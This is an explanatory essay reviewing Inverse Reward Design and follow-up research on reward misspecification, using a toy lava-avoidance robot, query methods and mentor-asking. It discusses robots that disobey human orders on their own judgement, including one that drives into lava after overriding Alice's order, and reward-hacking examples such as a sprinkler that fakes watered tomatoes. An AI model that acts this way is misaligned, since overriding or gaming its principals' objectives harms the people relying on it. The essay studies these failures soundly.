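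Another missing comparison is with a simple robot that refuses to enter any cell unlike those in training. It would also avoid lava, without inferring anything about Alice's wishes. IRD should do better on new terrain whose value the robot can work out. In the three-reading example, a patch of thin grass over dirt might read (0.5, 0.5, 0). Every candidate gives it a value of −1.5, so the IRD robot would cross it when that saved enough steps, while the simple robot would always go round. Lavaland has no terrain of this kind, so we can't tell from its results whether IRD does more than avoid unfamiliar terrain.

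### Real designers and random proxies

No person wrote a reward in the Lavaland experiment. In the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions, the researchers drew the proxy uniformly at random, which fits poorly with IRD's assumption that the designer kept her proxy because it produced good behavior in training. If the weights for dirt, grass, target and lava are independent draws from the same range, lava has the highest weight a quarter of the time, and a literal robot would then prefer lava to the target. In another quarter, lava has the lowest weight, and the literal robot avoids it by luck. These conditions can show that an IRD robot disregards an untested lava weight, but not that it can recover what a designer wanted from a reward she wrote.

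One NIPS reviewer called the test problems "simple toy MDPs" and wanted to see the method on a real-world problem with a reward from a human. Hadfield-Menell's thesis partly addresses this with studies in which people tuned reward weights using sliders. The first study had 30 participants and used an extended Lavaland with five terrains. The researchers showed participants the route that a hidden true reward produced and asked them to find weights that gave the same route. Participants did this for five maps, both separately (one proxy per map) and jointly (one proxy for all five). The researchers then measured regret on 100 new random maps.

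Separate proxies, combined using IRD, took less time to write and led to lower regret than a joint proxy used literally. Participants also rated them easier, at an average of 5.49 out of 7 compared with 2.35 for the joint proxy. Applying IRD to the joint proxy reduced its regret too, but not to the level of the separate proxies. A study with 60 participants and a simulated seven-joint robot arm gave similar results. Its features were the arm's distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table.

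So IRD can improve on rewards that people write, even without cautious planning. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, the robot plans with the average of its posterior. But the studies tested combining evidence from several environments, not whether the robot could handle a hazard absent from all of them. Participants could also see the right route, so they couldn't mistakenly approve a bad one because it looked reasonable.

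A further study, with 80 participants, examined the choice of training maps more directly. For each map, the researchers counted how many of the available rewards would produce the desired route. Participants spent less time on maps where many rewards worked, but sets of maps where fewer rewards worked led to lower regret in new environments. An easy map is easy partly because many different rewards work on it, so the designer's choice among them gives little information about what she wants. A map without lava is an extreme case, since every lava weight works equally well on it.

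### How many hazards a test needs

Repeating the same test gives a better estimate of how the robot handles lava, but not of how it handles other hazards. If a robot touches no lava in 100 independent runs, its true rate of contact on such maps is probably below 3%, because a robot with a 3% rate would have only about a 5% chance of avoiding lava in every run. If the researcher holds back five different hazards, a robot whose method works on only 55% of hazards has about a 5% chance of avoiding all five (0.55⁵). Five successes are therefore compatible with failure on nearly half of the hazards the robot might meet, even if the five are a fair sample.

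The sample may not be fair, because a researcher who knows how the method works may choose hazards it can detect. It would be better for one group to write the rewards and another, who know nothing about the method, to choose the hazards and benefits. The second group should include hazards that resemble familiar terrain, and maps on which every route crosses something new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot could usually find a test route similar to those in training, so Lavaland rarely forced it to choose between two unfamiliar options.

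### Attempts to scale up

Lavaland is small enough for the robot to plan exactly, which helps because IRD with the sampled normalising constant has to solve another planning problem for every new candidate reward. Evaluating 10,000 candidates takes just under three hours at one second each, but 27 years of computing if each requires a day of training a neural network, although a developer could run many in parallel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified this repeated planning as a bottleneck in 2017 and suggested agent models that plan approximately or learn to adapt quickly to new rewards. The robot-arm study shows that the movements can be fairly complex if a fast planner is available, but its reward had only four features.

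In a comment on *Immobile AI makes a move* (Armstrong, 2021), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that a project at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI had tried to scale up IRD but "it proved challenging to get working". He didn't say whether the obstacle was planning, inference or something else. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP in 2021 that existing inference methods couldn't track uncertainty about objectives in the way truly advanced systems would need.

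Armstrong's post proposes a test considerably harder than Lavaland. An agent in a simulated 3D world starts out fixed in place, with a laser that can move objects. It earns reward for dragging black cubes into the lower right corner of its view, where a second agent collects them. The researchers then let it walk around, without giving it more information about its reward. It could return to its old position and carry on as before, or keep a cube moving down and to the right in its view by turning its head. Both behaviours fit the original reward. The aim is for the agent to generate these and other candidate rewards itself, then find out what it needs to select the intended one, perhaps including more information from the programmers.

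This test holds back an ability rather than a terrain, and the agent has to form its own list of candidates instead of sampling weights on given features. Adam Gleave, another researcher, commented that IRD would do well here because it keeps an explicit distribution over rewards, but that Bayesian methods for learning from demonstrations or preferences would have the same advantage. Shah agreed, but didn't think the Berkeley centre had experience with deep neural network versions of those methods.

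## Hazards the robot's features cannot express

An IRD robot can be unsure only between the rewards in its hypothesis space, the set of reward functions it considers possible. Each candidate reward is a set of weights on features that somebody has to choose. The 50 readings in Lavaland allowed the candidates to value lava in many different ways. With fewer or worse features, all the candidates may give lava the same wrong value.

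### One brightness feature

Suppose the robot's camera reports a single number for each cell, its brightness. Dirt has brightness 0, lava 0.5 and the target 1 (all illustrative). The reward for a cell of brightness b is then

r(b) = a + w × b,

where a is a fixed amount per cell and w is the weight on brightness. If the robot has learned that dirt is worth −1 and the target 10, then a = −1 and w = 11. Lava is worth −1 + 5.5 = 4.5, and no other linear reward fits the two known values.

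On the small lava map, the short route comes to 10 − 4 + 2 × 4.5 = 15, and the detour is still worth 2. The literal agent preferred the short route by 4 points, but this robot prefers it by 13. Cautious planning doesn't help, because the average, the worst case and the CVaR of the short route are all 15. The short route's true reward is still −14.

Making the robot less sure about the target doesn't help either. Lava's value is always halfway between dirt's and the target's, so if the target could be worth anything from 5 to 15, lava could be worth from 2 to 7. A worst-case planner would count lava as 2, which is still better than dirt. A linear reward can make lava worse than dirt only by making the target even worse, and the robot has good evidence against such rewards because Alice's proxy sent it to the target on every training map.

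Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that IRD can't be expected to work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. They say the hypothesis space would be unlikely to contain such an approximation if Lavaland's terrains were coded as red, green and blue values.

The reason is that the robot would have only three colour weights but four terrains to value. The values of dirt, grass and the target normally determine all three weights, which then fix the value of lava from its colour, whatever Alice thinks of it. The robot can therefore be confident in a wrong value for lava. Adding a fixed amount per cell gives the robot a fourth number to choose. If each terrain has one exact colour, that is normally enough to let lava take any value, so the candidates disagree about lava again and a cautious planner has a reason to avoid it.

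### Why more data may not help

Bayes' rule compares the candidates with one another. The posterior probabilities add up to 1 even if every candidate is bad, and as evidence accumulates they concentrate on whichever candidate predicts it best.

The model that best predicts a person's choices can still be badly wrong about what that person values. Suppose a robot learns by watching Alice drive on 100 maps, one of which contains lava. A model without a lava feature might predict 99 of her routes. A model that includes lava but is slightly wrong about how she judges distance might predict only 97. If the robot picks the more accurate model, it will pick the one that ignores lava.

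Long-term goals cause the same problem. Someone who does dull physiotherapy exercises every day for months to run again behaves, on almost all of those days, like someone who enjoys the exercises. A learner could give more weight to the few predictions that distinguish these explanations, but it would first have to identify them.

The robot's assumptions about the person can also be wrong. If ash covers the lava and Alice drives onto it by mistake, a robot that assumes she can see everything will infer that she finds lava acceptable. If she keeps putting off a repair she cares about, a robot that assumes she plans consistently will infer that she doesn't care about it. In both cases the robot may have the right features and still assign them the wrong weights.

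### Orders the robot refuses

A robot with missing features can do worse than one that obeys every order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines this in a repeated game. In each round, a human orders an action and the robot either carries it out or does something else. Both want the same reward, but only the human knows its weights, so the robot has to estimate them from the orders. The human makes mistakes, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(value / β). A higher β means more mistakes, the reverse of its meaning in IRD. What happens in one round has no effect on the next. The standard simulation has ten actions per round, each with ten randomly drawn features, and β is 2.

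The researchers measure the robot's obedience, the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, the extra reward it expects to earn compared with following every order. If the robot's model is correct and it plans with the mean of its posterior, its advantage is never negative, and it is positive if the human makes mistakes. Such a robot obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are actually best.

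Milli and colleagues tested wrong feature lists by giving the robot too many or too few features. The robot planned with the weights that made the past orders most probable, so its choices didn't depend on the β it assumed. With too many features, it was more obedient than with the correct list and still eventually reached the maximum advantage. With too few, it was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could be negative, in which case the human would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. The researchers conclude that it is far better to include too many features than too few.

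The brightness robot would make this mistake with lava. If Alice orders it to take the detour, it compares the detour's 2 points with the lava route's 15, concludes that she has made an error and drives into the lava. But it should treat her order as very surprising, because if she chose between the two routes with probabilities proportional to exp(reward), she would pick the detour about twice in a million times.

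The paper uses such surprises to detect missing features. It calls an order undominated if some set of weights would make the ordered action the best one. Suppose the robot's possible actions have brightness 0, 0.5 and 1. The best action is 1 if the weight on brightness is positive and 0 if it is negative. No weight makes 0.5 the best, so an order to choose it suggests that the robot is missing a feature. The robot in the paper obeys its first ten orders regardless and checks separately whether each one is undominated. If too many are not, it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot earned more than the ordinary one when features were missing and as much when none were.

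However, the check can miss a small gap in the robot's features. If the robot has one feature and ten actions, only the highest and lowest actions can ever be best, so it will soon receive an order it can't explain. If it has nine of the ten features and lacks only lava, it can explain any order and will pass the check every time. This is because the actions are then ten random points in nine dimensions, which are all corners of the shape they form, and each corner is best for some set of weights.

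### When no candidate explains the input

Robots that track their uncertainty usually estimate which hypothesis is right. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot also assess whether any hypothesis is right, by estimating β together with the weights. β again has its IRD meaning, so a high value means a close fit. If some set of weights explains what the person did, the posterior favours those weights with a high β, but if none does, β is low whatever the weights.

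Suppose the brightness robot considers three values of β equally likely before Alice orders the detour. All its candidates have the same rewards and differ only in β.

| β | Probability that Alice orders the detour | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.000002 | Almost 0 |

After a single order, the robot is convinced that it can predict very little about what Alice will do from its rewards. If she had ordered the short route, the three probabilities would have been 0.22, 0.34 and 0.44, so one order that fits the rewards is only weak evidence for a high β.

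Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. Twelve people guided the arm by hand. When they were told to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the probability spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β, as it should.

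The method failed when a feature the robot already knew happened to fit the person's behaviour. From a different starting position, some people who were protecting their clothes also kept the cup well away from the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Alice's robot could make the same error if her detour round the lava also happened to avoid some grass.

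The method can also raise false alarms when the robot has the right feature. The robot's best way to keep the cup close to the table was to push it down at once and slide it along, but people lowered it gradually. Single demonstrations therefore looked like poor fits, and the robot needed all twelve demonstrations to identify the goal clearly.

In a separate study, twelve participants corrected the arm while it was moving. The researchers compared estimating β with treating every correction as meaningful. Estimating β led to significantly lower regret when the robot lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001), but there was no significant difference when it had the feature. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes in the robot's behaviour with this method. They did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted, which makes sense, because the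 method stops the robot from learning the wrong thing from a correction but does not teach it what the person wanted.

The right response to low confidence depends on the situation. Bobu and colleagues suggest that in some assistive tasks the robot could dismiss a correction it can't explain and carry on. On the lava map, this would be disastrous, because when Alice pushed the robot away from the lava, it would ignore the push and go back. The robot in *Should Robots be Obedient?* responds to a poor fit by obeying, which is much safer if the person can see a hazard that the robot can't represent. A robot could also stop and ask for clarification.

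Surplus features made the robot more obedient in the repeated game, but they cause a problem here because the more rewards a robot can express, the more likely one of them is to fit a given action by accident. Bobu and colleagues regard this as a fundamental difficulty and say the robot will need many varied examples of human input to overcome it. Their method also can't distinguish missing features from a wrong model of how people choose.

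### Noticing unfamiliar input

All these checks need a person to act when the hazard is present. Alice may not be there when the robot reaches its first lava field, but the robot might still detect the hazard from its camera reading. Every reading on her training maps was close to 0 or 1, so a reading of 0.5 is new, even though the robot is certain of its value. A detector can compare raw readings with those from training without using the reward.

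How well this works depends on the noise. Suppose readings vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the detector flags anything more than 0.3 from both familiar values. It then flags about 95% of lava cells and about 0.27% of dirt cells, so a route with 100 dirt cells has a 24% chance of at least one false alarm. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the threshold must rise to 0.6 to keep false alarms equally rare. The familiar ranges then overlap in the middle, and the detector hardly ever flags lava.

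A better sensor can help even if the reward doesn't use it. A colour camera might distinguish red lava from brown dirt, so a detector that uses colour could stop a robot whose reward depends only on brightness. But a detector can't find a hazard that gives the same readings as familiar ground on every sensor. It also can't determine whether something new is good or bad.

### Teaching the robot a new feature

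The robot needs a feature for lava before it can penalise lava. In the brightness example, a suitable feature would be 1 for readings near 0.5 and 0 for readings near 0 or 1. If its weight is v, each lava cell is worth 4.5 + v. The robot takes the detour when v is below −6.5, and v = −14.5 gives lava its true value of −10. With this feature added, the remaining problem is an untested weight, which IRD was designed to handle. The robot can hold a distribution over v and plan cautiously.

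*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) presents FERL, a method that lets a person teach a robot a missing feature directly. It starts when someone pushes the robot's arm and the estimated β falls below a threshold. The robot then prompts the person for feature traces, in which the person moves the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach the robot to keep away from a laptop, for instance, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance seems comfortable.

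A neural network learns the feature φ(s), a number between 0 and 1 for each state s, from the order of the states in each trace. An earlier state should have a higher value than a later one, and the probability that s ranks above s′ is

e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′)).

Traces in the robot experiments averaged 39 states, and ten traces of that length give the network 7,410 pairs of states to compare. Another 90 pairs train the network to give all the starting points similar values, and likewise all the end points. The new feature enters the reward with a weight of zero, and the robot then uses the original push to adjust that weight.

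The researchers compared FERL with a method that learns a reward from complete demonstrations, using three tasks with one unknown feature each. FERL's reward was closer to the true one with any number of traces or demonstrations up to ten. In a further study, twelve people taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features were far more accurate than untrained networks and not significantly worse than experts' features (p = 0.096), though a study this small could easily miss a real difference. All the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach, so they did not have to work out what the robot was missing.

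Traces for lava would be awkward to give, because they should start where the feature is strongest, in the lava. Alice could use a simulator, or start at the edge and tell the robot that the feature is only partly present there, since FERL accepts ratings for the two ends of a trace. Learning a feature also depends on the network's input, which in FERL was 27 numbers for the positions of joints and objects. The researchers found it surprisingly hard to train on positions and orientations together, and they left camera images to future work.

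A later extension, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), lets people teach the robot features one at a time before it learns a reward from demonstrations. Alice could use it to teach the robot a lava feature without waiting for a correction the robot can't explain, but only if she had already thought of lava.

### Letting a language model propose the feature

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model, GPT-4o, to find the missing feature. The method, ALGAE, starts with one feature, distance to the goal. It plans the best route under the current reward and pairs it with a route a person demonstrated. GPT-4o receives both routes, with descriptions of the task and environment, and proposes the feature most likely to explain the difference. GPT-4o then writes code to compute that feature.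 ALGAE refits the weights to the demonstrations and repeats the process until the planned route is close enough to the demonstrated one.

The tests in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (ALGAE) include a five-by-five version of Lavaland and a similar map with a stove. The paper reports that on both, ALGAE recovered the missing feature almost perfectly and generalised well to unseen maps. Two simpler methods that relied on prompting alone also did well but tended to add many irrelevant features. When two features were missing, such as distance from a laptop and the orientation of a cup, ALGAE improved its reward step by step.

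These results don't cover Alice's situation, because the person had already demonstrated a route that avoided the lava. On her training maps, the planned and demonstrated routes would match, and ALGAE would stop without asking about lava. Stopping was also easier in the simulations than it would be in practice, because they compared routes using the true features, which a deployed robot wouldn't have. Peng and colleagues suggest ideally using a person's judgement instead.

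### Features that demonstrations leave unclear

A robot may also have a feature but little evidence about how much it matters. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for such features by measuring how much each one varies across demonstrations. If the distance to a laptop is always about the same, the person was probably controlling that distance. If it varies widely, she may not care about it, or she may have been concentrating on something else. The robot tells her which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind.

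Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm carrying a mug. Before giving new demonstrations, they heard an explanation naming the unclear feature, watched the robot's current behaviour or received no guidance. On a scale where 1 is the full range across the test trajectories, true reward rose by 0.021 with the explanation, but fell by 0.016 after they watched the robot and by 0.018 with no guidance.

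These changes are small, and the improvement depended on how the learner used the new demonstrations. After an explanation, the learner weighted the data on the assumption that the person had attended mainly to the named feature. Without this weighting, the change in the explanation condition was −0.017, about the same as in the others. When every condition used the weighting, the differences were no longer significant. The benefit may therefore come largely from telling the learner what the person was thinking about. The study's explanations also always named the right feature, which a deployed robot couldn't guarantee.

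The method could be badly wrong about a hazard that never appeared in the demonstrations. If no demonstration contains lava, the lava feature is always zero and has no variance. Because the method takes low variance as a sign of careful control, it would rate lava as the feature the person had handled best. A programmer could add a check for features that never vary, but the check would cover only features already on the list.

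### Do language and vision models solve the problem?

Lava is an easy hazard for a modern language model, which already represents it as dangerous. A model that also takes images may recognise it in a photograph. Alice's robot could use such a model to supply both a lava feature and a prior for that feature's weight. The prior wouldn't need to be very strong. On the small lava map, if lava is worth either −10 or 0, a robot that averages over the two values will take the detour once the probability of −10 is above 20%. This weakens the original story considerably, because Alice no longer has to think of lava herself.

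The robotics results support this up to a point. GPT-4o could propose avoiding lava or a stove after seeing how two routes differed. In simulations by Merker and colleagues, GPT-5.2 used a description of the coffee-carrying task to filter irrelevant features, such as the distances to an apple and a fork, out of a list of eight. This left the robot with fewer features to ask about, and its reward generally improved faster than with randomly chosen questions. But both experiments involved hazards that are common knowledge and gave the software the positions it needed, so they didn't test whether a model can spot a hazard in camera images.

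Recognition errors could bring the original problem back. Suppose a vision model identifies lava correctly 95% of the time, and the robot uses brightness when the model fails. If the model recognises one of the two lava cells on the short route, that route is worth 10 − 4 − 10 + 4.5 = 0.5 and the robot takes the detour. It enters the lava only if the model misses both cells. The chance of this is 0.25% if the errors are independent, but 5% if the lava on a map is so alike that the model recognises either all of it or none.

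General knowledge also doesn't include every hazard. A floor may look dry but have fresh varnish on it, and one vase on a shelf may be an heirloom while the others are cheap. The robot couldn't learn either fact from general text about floors and vases. Asking a model to list everything that could go wrong only partly solves this, since prompting alone produced many irrelevant features in much simpler settings, and a cautious robot might refuse to move if it treated them all as possible hazards. If the list is filtered, the robot will never ask about a feature that the model has wrongly dismissed.

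A robot can reduce some of these risks by keeping the vision model's probabilities instead of only its most likely label. Suppose the model assigns a high probability to the two unfamiliar cells being red carpet, which is worth −1 like dirt, but they might be lava. If the robot uses only the label, the cells count as carpet under every candidate reward, and the short route is worth 4. If it also uses the probability p of lava, each cell is worth −1 − 9p on average, and the robot takes the detour when p is above 1/9, or about 11%.

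## Deciding whether to avoid, enter or ask

A robot that isn't sure whether the cells ahead are lava can go round them, risk crossing them, or ask Alice. If it goes round, it misses out on reward whenever the unfamiliar cells turn out to be good. If the two unseen cells on the small map are gold worth +10 each, the short route earns 26, but the cautious robot still takes the detour and earns 2.

### What an answer is worth

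Suppose again that the unseen cells could be worth −10, 0 or +10 each, with equal probability (all the numbers for this map are illustrative). A robot that learns the answer before it sets off takes the detour for 2 if the cells are harmful, and otherwise takes the short route for 6 or 26. On average it gets

(2 + 6 + 26) / 3 ≈ 11.3.

Without the answer, a robot that maximises the average takes the short route and gets 6 points, while a worst-case planner takes the detour and gets 2. The answer therefore adds 5.3 points for the robot that maximises the average and 9.3 for the worst-case planner. Asking is worthwhile if the answer adds more points than Alice's time and the robot's delay take away.

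Asking "Are these cells harmful?" is worth just as much as asking for their exact value. After a yes, the robot takes the detour for 2, and after a no, it takes the short route, which then averages 16. Asking "Are these cells gold?" is worth less. After a no, the cells are equally likely to be worth −10 or 0, so the short route averages −4 and the robot takes the detour. Its average with this question is (26 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 10, so the question is worth 4 points to the averaging robot.

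Whether to ask also depends on how likely the danger is. Suppose the cells are worth either −10 or 0, and asking a question subtracts 1 point.

| Probability of −10 | Best average without asking | Average after asking, less the cost | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.6 | 4.9 | Enter |
| 20% | 2 | 4.2 | Ask |
| 50% | 2 | 3 | Ask |
| 90% | 2 | 1.4 | Avoid |

The robot should ask when the probability is between about 6% and 75%. Outside that range it is confident enough that the answer probably wouldn't change its route. The range widens if the same terrain will appear again, because Alice only has to answer once.

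If asking carries a penalty, a strict worst-case planner would never ask if it also used the worst case to decide whether to do so. After the worst possible answer, it would take the same detour it would have taken anyway, and it would also have incurred the penalty. A robot that chooses its routes by the worst case therefore needs another rule for deciding when to ask, such as one based on the average benefit of asking.

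### Choosing the question

*Active Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of a program that buys plane tickets for Alice. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye (a flight with an overnight leg). Her first reward penalises only the price, so the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the program switches to the $7 nonstop flight she wants, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten to penalise red-eyes because the program never wrongly picked one, and the next time it buys a cheap red-eye she doesn't want.

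Plain IRD learns from her finished reward only that the $7 flight was the best on that list. In the active method, she chooses between two rewards that both ignore stops. With one, an agent would buy the $6 red-eye, and with the other, an $8 daytime flight. She wouldn't normally buy either flight, but if she chooses the reward that leads to the $8 one, that shows she minds flying overnight.

Comparing inferior options can reveal a great deal. If there are ten candidate rewards and the designer never makes a mistake, plain IRD can identify the best one. Asking the designer to compare pairs can reveal the full ranking, out of 3,628,800 possible orders.

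Alice can answer by looking at the behaviour each reward produces. Long lists of rewards may be hard to compare, so the method also has feature queries. In these, she sets the weights of a few features, perhaps with sliders, and the program fixes the others at informative values. There are over 75 million ways to choose five rewards from a pool of 100, so the program builds the list one reward at a time, which takes about 500 evaluations. In the experiments, this worked as well as searching through 10,000 random lists.

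The program picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)].

H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answer is. The second term subtracts the unpredictability that comes from Alice's errors. Suppose the robot asks her to choose between lava weights of 0 and −10 on the small lava map, which is effectively a choice between the short route and the detour. If true lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 are equally likely and β = 0.5, as in the paper's simulations, her answer has an entropy of 0.95 bits. Her errors account for 0.18 bits of this, so the question provides about 0.78 bits of information.

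On a map without lava, both weights produce the same route, so Alice has no reason to prefer one. Her answer has an entropy of 1 bit, but all of it is noise, so the question provides no information. The paper acknowledges that its method can't infer the weight of a feature missing from the training environment. The flight example works because the training list included both overnight and daytime flights.

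Information gain also differs from the value of an answer. If Alice makes no errors, "Are these cells harmful?" and "Are these cells gold?" both provide 0.92 bits, but the first is worth 5.3 points and the second 4. A program that chooses questions by information gain could also ask about preferences that will never affect its choices.

The researchers tested the method on a larger version of the flight problem, with 100 flights and 20 random features, and on a 10×10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects that the robot had to approach or avoid. They asked 20 questions about one training environment and measured regret in 100 new ones. A simulated designer answered the questions using the true reward, with some random errors.

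Plain IRD did better on the first question because it let the designer choose from every candidate at once. After as few as five questions, short lists led to lower regret, even when the program picked them at random. Choosing the lists by information gain lowered regret further. Feature queries worked well with only one adjustable weight, even when the true reward had interactions between features that the queries couldn't express. But when the inference wrongly assumed a linear reward, the robot's uncertainty fell while its regret stayed high. The test environments had the same 20 features as the training environment, so the experiments didn't include an unseen hazard.

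### Asking about features that appear later

The robot could instead ask its questions about the environments where it works. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) groups these environments into batches. The program chooses one question for each batch, and the designer answers it separately for each environment. The updated posterior is the starting point for the next batch. Until the robot has learned the reward, it plans cautiously, for example by subtracting the variance of each cell's reward from its average.

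The experiments used 12×12 grids. When all the features were present from the start, the method found the true reward after 10 to 30 inferences, depending on batch size. In another experiment, some features were zero everywhere at first, and each new batch introduced a few more. The robot needed about 40 inferences to reach optimal behaviour. Each inference uses one answer about one environment, so a person would have had to give about 40 answers.

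The result is odd because the robot seems to have learned quickly about features it hadn't seen. The experiment had six batches, each with two questions about five environments, or 60 inferences in total. The fortieth inference came at the end of the fourth batch, before the last features had appeared. This may be because the candidate rewards were a finite sample, as in the original active method. If the sample contains a million lists of weights, knowing six of the weights to within a tenth of their ranges leaves about one list, which also specifies the weights of features the robot has never encountered. A robot with independent beliefs about each weight couldn't learn about lava this way.

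The paper is also a single-author preprint, and it uses simulated answers. The reward already included a term for each new feature, with a weight to be learned, so the robot never had to discover that a feature was missing.

The cautious planner sometimes penalized uncertainty so heavily that the robot ignored its goal and stayed in cells it considered safe, a problem Liampas calls "blindness to success". On the small lava map, for example, with weights of −10, 0 and +10, the reward of each unseen cell has a variance of about 67. Subtracting this variance for both unseen cells gives the short route a score of about −127, so the robot would choose a detour of 137 dirt cells instead. Yet even if both unseen cells are lava, the short route is worth −14, the same as a detour of 24 dirt cells. Liampas also warns that a planner with an extreme variance penalty might choose a harmful action simply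 because it was certain of the reward.

### Correcting a reward after a bad run

Questions about reward functions can be difficult for people to answer, but they may find it easier to say which of two runs they prefer. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such preferences to correct a proxy. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a learned correction g to the proxy reward for each transition:

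repaired reward = proxy reward + g.

The program trains a policy on the current reward and pairs its runs with runs from a reference policy, such as an older controller. A person picks the better run in each pair, the program updates g, and the process repeats.

On the small lava map, Alice would prefer the detour to the literal robot's route. The program could satisfy her preference by raising the reward for the detour or lowering it for the lava route. The method favours lowering it, because it penalises corrections to the reward for the route she prefers. It also penalises changes where the proxy already matches her preference. Both penalties weaken over time, in case the assumptions behind them are wrong.

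One preference doesn't determine how large the correction should be. Lowering the reward for each lava cell by 3 makes the short route worth 0, so the robot takes the detour, which is worth 2. But if another map has a detour of 12 dirt cells, worth −2, the robot would go through the lava again and Alice would have to correct the reward a second time.

The researchers tested the reward-repair method on four tasks with faulty proxy rewards: pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing, traffic control and watering tomatoes in a grid world. In the tomato task, the agent can visit a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered. By the end of each experiment, the method matched or beat every alternative, including methods that learned a reward from preferences alone. It also outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks. Its advantage over each alternative was statistically significant at some point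 in every task except traffic control. But in the insulin task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse.

These results come from three random seeds per task and simulated preferences based on the true reward. The paper's regret bounds apply to a version with an extra exploration step, which the experiments left out. By a different theorem, once the policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference policy if the preferences contain no errors, but the simulated preferences were noisy.

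Reward repair handles a proxy that already causes bad behavior in training, which IRD isn't designed to do. But it relies on runs that reveal the fault. In a simulator with lava, Alice could watch the robot drive into it and express a preference. If the robot first encounters lava in the real world, her preference comes too late to save that robot.

### Limiting the number of surprises

If Alice checks the robot's plan before it moves, a bad plan takes some of her attention but doesn't destroy the robot. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how often an agent would propose a bad plan over a series of tasks. Each task has its own known reward, such as points for parking, and the human also has a fixed reward, unknown to the agent, for things like courtesy to pedestrians. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of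 the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the human is surprised and demonstrates what she would have done.

The agent keeps a region that contains every reward she might have, and plans with the reward at its centre. Each surprise rules out roughly half of the region. The agent encloses the rest in a new ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an oval, and plans with the new centre. With d unknown weights, the proof limits the total number of surprises to

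2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε),

which is of order d² log(d/ε). For four features and a tolerance of 0.1 on the paper's scale, that is about 175. With 20 features, it is about 4,400. These are guarantees for the worst possible sequence of tasks, so an agent may need far fewer demonstrations in practice. But Amin and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee an expected number below the order of d log(1/ε).

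The bound can't be used to predict when the surprises will come. Alice could approve a thousand plans on maps without lava and still face a bad plan on the next map. If the initial region is symmetric around zero, its centre gives lava a weight of zero, just like her proxy. So she can't stop checking after a long run of good plans.

The agent learns much faster if it can choose the tasks. In the paper, each state offers two actions, staying or moving to a reference state whose reward is zero. The agent adds a known bonus or penalty for staying and watches what the human does. If the human would stay on lava for a bonus of 0.8 but not for 0.6, the lava's reward is between −0.8 and −0.6. By adjusting the bonus, the agent halves the remaining range with each task, so seven tasks determine a reward between −1 and 1 to within 0.01. The same seven tasks can determine the rewards of all states at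 once.

This would solve the problem of the untested lava weight, since Alice could answer in a simulator without putting anyone on lava. But the agent must already be able to include lava in its tasks, so this approach doesn't help with a hazard that neither Alice nor the agent can represent.

The paper also considers an agent that acts first, with the human pointing out bad actions afterwards. The number of these surprises is still bounded, but the bound helps little if one of the actions destroys the robot.

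### Asking before an irreversible mistake

Most learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. Without this assumption, an agent that learns only by trying things can't tell whether to try a new action, because the action could lead to permanently high reward or permanent disaster. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent can ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation. The agent never observes its reward. Its regret is the difference between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and its own.

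Having a mentor isn't enough in general. The researchers prove that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or become almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent choose in another. An agent that asks about only a few sections has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess may carry little risk, but the risks add up. If each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe after 5,000 wrong guesses is about 99%.

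To get a guarantee, Plaut and colleagues add two main assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes aren't fatal. The second, which they call local generalisation, is that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one.

The algorithm learns a policy from the mentor's answers. Before acting, it looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its policy. Under the assumptions, both its regret and the proportion of steps on which it asks approach zero as the number of steps grows.

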